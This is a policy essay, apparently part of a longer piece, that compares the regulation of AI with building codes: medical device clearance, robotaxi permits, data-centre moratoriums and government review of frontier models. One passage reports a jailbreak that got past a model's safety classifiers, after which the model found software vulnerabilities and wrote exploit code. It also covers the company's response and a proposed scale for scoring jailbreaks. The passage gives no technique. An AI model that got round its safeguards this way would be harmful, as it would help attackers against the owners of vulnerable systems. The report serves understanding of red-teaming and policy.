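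American building departments have no equivalent process for the software that now runs some buildings. Michaels, a graduate student who has worked in construction management, notes in *It's Time to Treat New York's AI Building Systems the Same as Fire Systems* that New York City does not require inspection of the AI software that controls smoke fans or door locks in private buildings. A remote update made long after the inspector has left can change when an alarm sounds. Michaels proposes a review before occupancy and a new test every year or two. The repeat tests would not delay updates, but they would catch a bad one only after it had been installed.

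### Cleared but seldom used

In April 2018 the FDA authorised the first device that diagnoses a disease without a doctor reading the result. The system, now called LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. The review took about three months. More than 30 million Americans have diabetes and need regular eye checks, so the market was large.

Few American doctors were using AI medical devices by mid-2023, although the FDA had authorised more than 500. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for procedures that use AI devices. They found about 67,000 claims for AI assessment of coronary arteries and 15,000 for AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. No other AI procedure passed 10,000. Use was concentrated in richer, urban areas with teaching hospitals.

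Insurance claims understate use, because hospitals pay for many radiology tools out of their own budgets and don't bill for them separately. But adoption of these devices did take years, after approvals that took months, and payment is part of the reason. Doctors had no specific billing code for the eye test until 2021, three years after the FDA approved it. A clinic also has to buy the camera, train staff and arrange care for patients who test positive.

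Some hospital software spread faster without clearance. Epic, whose record systems many American hospitals use, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a tool that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool came with the record system, so hospitals could just switch it on. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases in their hospital while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. An FDA review might have uncovered this before the tool reached so many hospitals.

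### California's permits for driverless cars

Two California agencies license robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them, with separate stages for cars with and without a safety driver.

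Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, got a permit to test without a driver in October 2018, at first only around Mountain View. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities*, dates the first approval for public rides to October 2021. In March 2022 the company began carrying its own employees through San Francisco in driverless cars, and that December it applied to charge the public for such rides. The California Public Utilities Commission approved the application by three votes to one in August 2023. San Francisco's fire chief had objected that driverless cars were getting in the way of fire engines, but the city could not veto the approval.

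Waymo took almost five years to go from its first driverless permit to paid driverless service, and spent much of that time on development. The eight months its last application took were certainly a regulatory delay. A reasonable upper limit for how much the permits held Waymo back in San Francisco is 17 months, the time from the first employee rides to the commission's vote. Waymo kept a waiting list for another ten months after the vote.

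The same vote cleared Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had not shown officials the part of the video with the dragging. Within days Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, though no other state had ordered it to. General Motors, which had already lost billions of dollars on Cruise, ended the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension applied only to Cruise. Robotaxis remained legal, and Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand.

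### Permits or readiness?

Texas regulated self-driving cars much more lightly than California did. A 2017 law barred cities from regulating the cars and let them operate without a state permit if they were insured, recorded their own data and could obey traffic law. A 2025 law added a requirement for state authorisation. Arizona asked companies to certify that their cars met similar conditions. If permits set the pace of deployment, Waymo should have reached cities in these states well before comparable ones in California.

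| City | State's approach | Driverless Waymo rides open to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Light | October 2020 |
| San Francisco | Staged permits | June 2024 |
| Los Angeles | Staged permits | November 2024 |
| Austin | Light | March 2025 |
| San Antonio | Light | October 2026 |
| San Diego | Staged permits | October 2026 |

Phoenix opened first, by almost four years, but it has wide, dry streets as well as lenient rules, so we can't attribute its lead to rules alone. After Phoenix, cities didn't open in order of how lenient their rules were. Los Angeles opened before Austin, and Waymo (2026) announced San Antonio and San Diego on the same day, 14 October. According to Wessling, Waymo had begun removing safety drivers in San Antonio late in 2025, so the last step took most of a year even though Texas officials were hardly involved. Waymo had to prepare each city, build depots there and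 obtain cars.

Tesla's record in Texas fits this explanation. Electrek (2026), an electric vehicle news site, reported in May that Tesla's robotaxi service covered 25 square miles of Houston and up to 35 of Dallas, and that most of its rides still had a safety driver. Texas did not require one. Waymo's driverless service covered more than 1,400 square miles at the time.

In some states the law clearly sets the pace. New York, Massachusetts and New Jersey require a human operator behind the wheel, according to Vital City's *Where's Waymo?* (2026). New York City let Waymo test eight cars with safety drivers, but those permits expired on 31 March 2026. Elsewhere, Waymo had about 3,000 cars in 11 cities. A ban on driverless operation therefore keeps the service out of some of the country's densest taxi markets, while staged permits like California's seem to have delayed it by months.

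Federal rules have affected the design of robotaxis. The national safety standards assume a driver, so a car without a steering wheel needs an exemption. Amazon's Zoox, whose vehicle has no steering wheel, needed an exemption in 2025 even to demonstrate its cars to the public. Waymo's cars still have steering wheels, though nobody uses them in service.

Lighter rules carried some risk. In the 2025–26 school year, Austin's school district recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. A Californian permit might not have prevented this. A software update can correct such a fault across the whole fleet at once, but it can also introduce one. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, expects physical AI to spread slowly at first because of capital costs, safety certification and work on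 each site, and then to change through software updates faster than regulators can follow.

### Pauses on data centres

Most AI runs in data centres, buildings full of servers that can use as much electricity as a city. As with any large building, the developer needs zoning approval and building permits. Data centres usually also need an air permit for backup generators or gas turbines. A local council can therefore refuse a data centre even though it has no authority over what the AI does.

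*The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports more than 300 local moratoriums, which temporarily halt approvals of new data centres. Localities passed 173 of them in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (Denver7, 2026) gives a higher count, which includes outright bans. In July, New York became the first state to act, pausing permits for up to a year for facilities that use 50 megawatts or more (Jackson and Bernard, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

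Voters mostly support the restrictions. Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres by 4 November, and that 46 of the results favoured tighter control. Boise then adopted a moratorium on very large data centres, although nobody had applied to build one there.

Texas, the largest market, has changed course twice. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection, and approvals were halted until the audits were completed (Cobler and Martinez, 2026, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*). In September he extended the halt to environmental permits, but two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions in the following weeks (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*).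 Abbott lost the November election, and regulators resumed the permits two weeks later (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium in January (Focal News, 2026, *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause*).

### How much has stopped

Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports an October analysis by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data-centre forecasts to investors. Of about 21 gigawatts of capacity planned in areas with moratoriums, the firm found that only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. The other projects were either already protected from the new rules or would not need the affected permit until after the moratorium ended. The analysis left out the Texas pause.

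Other counts look far worse for developers. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of the year. Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) cites a count of 20 cancellations in the same period, double the previous quarterly record. Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026) reports that the energy research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50% of the projects due in 2026 to be late, for various reasons.

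The estimates differ mainly because they count different projects. Anyone with an option on some land can announce a data centre, and many announced projects have no customer, financing or power. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that most cancelled projects are of this kind. Their own forecast for the big technology companies' data centres in 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has some interest in this argument because its business depends on a reputation for ignoring hype, but construction figures support it. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026) reports a record 7,481 megawatts under construction in the main American markets in the first half of 2026, up 25% in a year.

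The SemiAnalysis audit probably misses some of the effect. Developers often withdraw a proposal before the vote and try another county, and no database records projects that were never proposed because the council was hostile. Gabriel and Kung had the same difficulty with developers who gave up on apartments in Los Angeles. Moving to another county leaves the national total unchanged, though it may delay the project.

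The effect could grow. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the top 20 states was already under construction, while most of the 62 gigawatts it forecasts for 2028 was not. Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the 2028 total. Its pause on environmental permits lasted eight weeks, but a pause that ran until new legislation took effect could last into late summer 2027.

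### Waiting for power

A local moratorium usually lasts months, while a new grid connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. A four-month moratorium may therefore add nothing to the wait. Apartment builders in Los Angeles faced a similar but smaller delay.

Speculative applications lengthen the queue for grid connections. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. Texas now requires applicants to prove control of a site and pay at least $100,000 for a study, and speculative requests have slowed. The fee is trivial for a real data centre, so this approval step probably speeds up serious projects by discouraging speculative ones.

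Data centre developers who can't wait for a grid connection build their own power plants, which need air permits. Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in New Mexico for the software company Oracle, planned two gas-fired plants. The permit applications proposed a limit for each plant just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which a plant counts as a major source and faces a stricter review. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,155 comments, they postponed the decision by three months and ordered a public hearing.

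In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. The air permit had led to a much cleaner design. But fuel cells also run on gas, and the state refused the pipeline a route across public land. Federal regulators then opened a full review after the developers missed a deadline for clearance from the state's historic preservation office. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029.

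### An old factory in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI avoided much of the permitting for a new data centre by reusing an existing building. In 2024 it installed a supercomputer called Colossus in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, that already had industrial zoning and 15 megawatts of power. Bloomberg Government's *AI and Data Center Infrastructure Face Zoning Law Hurdles* (2025), an opinion article by the head of a property software company, says that xAI had 100,000 AI chips running in 122 days. A new data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery.

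Fifteen megawatts is about a tenth of what that many chips need, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. It argued that temporary turbines needed no air permit, and ran them for about a year before the county issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. Residents of nearby neighbourhoods, where the air was already polluted, objected throughout. Reusing a factory was an ordinary building conversion, but xAI saved more time by treating a power plant as temporary equipment, which also removed the check on its emissions.

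Few developers can copy this, because there are not many empty factories with heavy wiring. The exception has also become harder to use in Memphis, where the council voted seven to five on 20 October 2026 for a 135-day pause on data centres, after a proposal for an 18-month pause failed in a tie.

Many of the new rules will probably end up setting conditions on data centres instead of banning them. According to Barkin and colleagues, 11 of the 20 main candidates for governor in ten important data-centre states wanted new projects to meet conditions such as paying for grid upgrades or studying water use, and nine wanted a pause. AI companies have plenty of money to meet such conditions, so the rules would change how data centres are cooled and powered more than how many are built.

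### Therapy and other licensed work

States can also keep AI out of work that requires a licence. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids anyone to provide therapy through AI and forbids licensed therapists to let AI make treatment decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and billing and, with the client's written consent, to help with records of sessions. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. The law probably does little about people who discuss their problems with a general chatbot, because the company that runs it doesn't offer therapy. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

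### Assistants that need no permit

ChatGPT and similar assistants reach many of the same people as these regulated products. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. The most-billed AI procedure in Wu and colleagues' study had 67,000 claims in five and a half years. The comparison is rough, since a question about a rash is not equivalent to a heart scan, but the first number is vastly larger.

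The FDA decides whether software needs clearance based on what its maker says it is for. A company needs clearance to sell software for detecting skin cancer, but not to sell a general assistant with a warning against relying on it for diagnosis, even if millions of users send it photographs of moles. Mobile homes once escaped local building codes in a similar way, because towns had insisted they were not houses.

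An AI product can also avoid the need for a permit if a human takes responsibility for what it does. Tesla's driver-assistance system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the owner must supervise it, so California does not require the permits that a robotaxi needs. At the end of 2025 Tesla reported 1.1 million active users of the system, several hundred times the number of Waymo's cars. In medicine, OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions and leaves the decision to them. The company said in 2025 that more than 40% of American physicians used it daily. These rules encourage companies to build AI products that advise a person, whether or not the person checks the advice carefully.

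Reviewers would also test some things that users of general assistants currently find out for themselves. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever method they normally would. The people using the models did poorly because they left out details or misread the answers. Testing the models alone would have missed this problem, though the models dated from 2024 and newer ones may do better.

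Stricter rules for cleared products could widen the gap. If clearance delayed a skin-cancer app or raised its price, some patients would see a doctor, and others would send a photo of their skin to an assistant that nobody has tested for that purpose.

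## Government review of advanced AI models before release

General AI assistants reached hundreds of millions of people without a permit. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models three days after releasing them. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to hold back a launch. By December the government had finished review rules that it would not publish, six companies had promised to hire outside auditors, and Congress had passed no law requiring any of these steps.

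### An order that ruled out licensing

The government's main worry was hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. While the White House debated its response, Kevin Hassett, director of its National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines. Technology companies and other parts of the White House objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a think tank commentary. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before outside partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final version set the limit at 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis.

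President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and may help choose those partners. The agencies had 60 days to work out the details.

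The 30 days come before the first partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last. It also has no step at which an official approves or refuses a release. One clause states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A commentary in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that this clause ruled out an "FDA for AI", but that the rest of the section created a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which such a system would need.

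### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

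At 5:21 pm on 12 June the government sent Anthropic a directive under export control law, which normally restricts sending sensitive technology abroad. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

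According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

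Anthropic repeated the tasks with models that were already available. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. A builder seeking an alternative-methods approval makes the same argument.

If Anthropic is right, the shutdown protected nobody from that technique. But the company had an interest in the result, and the government never published its evidence. A jailbreak that produces only harmless output may also lead to a harmful one, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

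The procedure is easier to criticise. The International Building Code requires an official who stops work on a building to state in writing the reason and the conditions for resuming, and the builder can appeal to a board. Anthropic received a letter without specifics, and officials described some evidence to it verbally. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but only through a process that Congress has set out in law. It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps.

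David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return to general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

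The model came back with a new classifier, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker abilities that other tools lack, worked for many kinds of attack, took little skill to use, or was easy to find. The scale would give officials a written basis for acting, but the companies it applies to are writing the first version, much as the 3D-printing companies helped write the test for printed walls.

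### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the US government wanted the company's next model to go first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026).

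OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June began a limited preview of GPT-5.6. It called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case, according to Fortune (2026). But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", saying that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against hackers. The Commerce Department cleared a wider release after more government testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the general release to 9 July.

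In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was below its "critical" level for hacking. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the components of an attack, but did not put together a complete attack without help. The next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first that OpenAI rated critical. This time OpenAI itself slowed the release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Altman later confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra too, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

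### The unpublished framework

In late July it was still unclear how the review would work, which models counted as frontier models and whether companies could really decline (Hess (2026), *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The agencies' 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 3 August the White House announced that the review framework was complete, but it would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day officials went through the document with representatives of more than ten companies at a closed meeting. As of 10 September the White House had not published it, according to CBS News, and Axios reports that it has no plans to do so.

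People at the meeting disclosed some details. Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the framework covers only closed models, which users reach through the developer's own service. For now it leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary lead the work together. Before the meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used and why it had restricted Anthropic's models.

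There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking test secret, because an AI company that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, much as English developers may design lower blocks to stay under the 18-metre line. But the government could still publish the timetable, the official who decides and the way to appeal. Without that information, a small company that missed the meeting can't prepare for the review.

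The framework exempts open-weight models, even though their releases would be the hardest to undo. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because it and its partners controlled the computers the model ran on, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### How long each model waited

The September dates for Anthropic come from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and the others from the companies' announcements and the news reports above.

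| Model | Ready or planned date | Restricted stage | General release | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Off for everyone from 12 June | 9 June, then again 1 July | 19 days offline |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June, partners only | Off from 12 June, with some US organisations readmitted after 26 June | None | At least 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Trusted partners from 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |
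| Claude Fable 5.1 | Unknown | Unknown | 1 September | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Unknown | Vetted partners from 1 September | None | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Selected organisations from 3 September | Promised within days | Unknown, partly OpenAI's own choice |

The known delays are two to three weeks, much shorter than the 20 weeks a typical new high-rise waits at England's gateway 2. But Fable 5 was offline for nearly a quarter of the 12 weeks before its successor was released.

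GPT-5.6 gives the clearest figure for the delay, because Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch on the day the preview began. The 13 days may still overstate the government's effect, because OpenAI also defended a phased release in its announcement, saying its tests couldn't cover every way people might use the model.

Other figures in the table probably leave out part of the wait. US officials and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and Anthropic has not disclosed whether it could have released the model sooner without their involvement. Nobody outside the companies knows when the September models were ready. A review can also overlap with the company's own tests. If OpenAI needed four weeks to test Astra and the government's review started at the same time, a three-week review would have added nothing to the wait,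 and a six-week review would have added two weeks.

The table also can't include models that companies withheld or weakened because they expected trouble in review. Gabriel and Kung's records of Los Angeles apartments had the same gap.

### Licensing in all but name

Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He made the case on the legal site Lawfare in October (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*) and in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a licence, but together the steps gave the president control over which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The shutdown of Anthropic's models showed what could happen to a company that displeased the administration, so when officials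 made a request of OpenAI two weeks later, the company had good reason to treat it as an order.

Conner worries mainly about abuse. A president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold up one company's release while letting a favoured competitor go ahead. The administration had already been fighting Anthropic in court over a defence contract. But Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

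Criticism also comes from the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published by the Foundation for American Innovation on 26 June, says its author was right to predict that the order would turn into an involuntary preapproval system. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad presidential discretion and avoids the usual rulemaking procedure, in which the public can comment and courts can review the outcome.

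The White House says the programme is voluntary and points to the clause that denies creating a licence. Read literally, the clause is compatible with everything that happened, because it limits only its own section of the order, and a later section preserves the powers agencies already had under other laws, including export control. Lutnick's letter ended a licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that had been in force for 18 days.

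Whether the framework works as a licence depends on what happens to a company that refuses to take part, and no company has publicly refused. A rule can be voluntary in law but hard to avoid in practice, as warranties on new British homes are. Unlike AI companies, though, British builders can read the requirements they are expected to meet.

### Auditors by the end of December

In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Trump. Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The commitment has no legal force and originally had no dates.

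On 3 December the White House published steps for AI companies to take, after a meeting between the companies and its Super Intelligence Force, which is led by the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

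Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. The company also chooses the auditor. Building owners in the United States hire their own special inspectors for difficult work too, but those inspectors must report to the local building official, who can withhold the certificate of occupancy. The December commitments do not require the company to send the auditors' findings to anyone outside it. No deadline depends on a model's release, so the accord is unlikely to delay one. It could still affect how models are built if the auditors find problems and the board acts on them.

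### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on advanced AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who checks the models.

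| Bill | Main requirement | Who tests the model | Nearest equivalent in construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent verifiers | Building permit |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | Evaluation report |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government safety standards, before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside the company | Inspector in a home factory |

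Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to a building permit. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as putting the administration's current practice into law. It would answer some of Conner's objections, because a statutory licence has conditions that people can read and a court can enforce.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act similarly relies on outside verifiers but has the fewest detailed requirements. Without binding federal standards, an official who wanted to block a model would have to judge the danger case by case, as local building officials do when a builder proposes a method the code doesn't prescribe.

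The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The arrangement resembles the factory inspection of modular homes and the permanent posting of government inspectors at American nuclear power plants. An embedded evaluator can see how a company trains and uses a model, while an outside tester may see only the finished product for a few weeks. However, inspectors who spend years inside one company may start to share its outlook.

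SAFE would also cover internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model for its own work. The June order gives the government a period of access before outside partners receive a model, but the developer can use it internally in the meantime. Under construction law, a company that builds an office for its own staff needs the same certificate of occupancy as one that builds offices to rent. Covering internal use matters more for AI than for buildings, because a company can use an unreleased model to help develop the next one.

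Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Building codes have no exact equivalent, but they had a similar effect when they raised height limits for timber towers in steps as fire tests accumulated.

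The draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other provisions would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 12 weeks, and at that rate there would be six more versions in those 18 months.

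Only SAFE has a Republican backer, and one Republican is unlikely to be enough. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, so the bills may have better prospects if their sponsors reintroduce them, but they would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Who picks the verifier

Private verifiers like those in MONITOR and FRONTIER appeared earlier in academic proposals. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI safety, and published a revised version in 2023. They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves lack public accountability.

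In their scheme the government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to meet it. Every AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the target, and the government can take away the licence of any that fails. The bills in Congress are more cautious, since the government would keep the power to block a model. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, would have let state-approved bodies certify AI developers and given certified companies some protection in lawsuits, but it did not become law.

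Competing verifiers have had mixed results in construction. ICC-ES and Intertek compete for American manufacturers' business, though local officials make the final decision. New Zealand's private certifiers disappeared when insurers stopped covering them, and England's private inspectors had a commercial reason to be lenient.

Hadfield and Clark expected this problem and proposed that the government judge verifiers by results. That could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to reveal which verifiers are lax. It works much less well for rare disasters. Leaky walls took years to show up in New Zealand, and a verifier that carelessly passed a dangerous AI model might have a perfect record until the model caused a catastrophe. A government relying on verifiers would therefore need to retest some models itself, and probably to assign verifiers to companies instead of letting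 companies choose. Assigning them would remove some of the competition the idea depends on.

Another option is a single verifier for the whole industry. According to Gao, Google has proposed an independent body, with industry support and federal oversight, to verify voluntary safety audits. A company couldn't shop around for a lenient verifier, but the industry as a whole would have a strong interest in how the body behaved.

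### Building codes for software

The comparison with building codes is older than today's AI models. In 2013 the computer security researcher Carl Landwehr proposed "a building code for building code". Landwehr argued that programmers already knew how to prevent many common security flaws but often did not bother, so the industry should write down the methods that worked and expect people to follow them. In 2015 Landwehr and Tom Haigh published such a code for the software in medical devices. It was largely prescriptive, recommending, for example, programming languages that rule out common memory errors. No official enforced it, so its influence depended on manufacturers and their customers.

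A similar code for advanced AI would be harder to write because nobody has a comparable list of proven methods. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any current model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Proposals for regulating frontier models have therefore focused on procedures. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), for example, called for agreed safety standards, registration and reporting by developers, and enforcement that might include licences. Without proven methods to put in the standards, a licence mostly certifies that the company ran certain tests and that someone was satisfied with the results.

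### Europe's missing standards

The European Union went further and wrote legal requirements for AI before the technical details existed. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires makers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. These systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. The Act is a performance-based code, since it leaves open how accurate a hiring tool has to be.

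Technical standards were supposed to fill in such details. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty, much as a builder can use a table of joist sizes without calculating the loads. Without the standards, each company has to make its own case to the regulator, which may disagree. The two bodies missed the deadline, and the duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

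The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. Under its plan, the duties would have started a few months after it declared the standards and other guidance ready, with a final date in case it never did. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the *National Law Review*. The duties for hiring, credit and similar uses were delayed 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products were delayed a year, to 2 August 2028.

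Fixed dates are easier to plan around than North Carolina's conditional start date for its building code, but they don't make the committees work faster. If the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice between enforcing vague duties and granting another delay.

When North Carolina postponed its new building code, inspectors could still enforce the old one. The EU had no earlier AI code to enforce when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to a hiring tool, but its maker doesn't have to show that the tool meets those requirements until December 2027.

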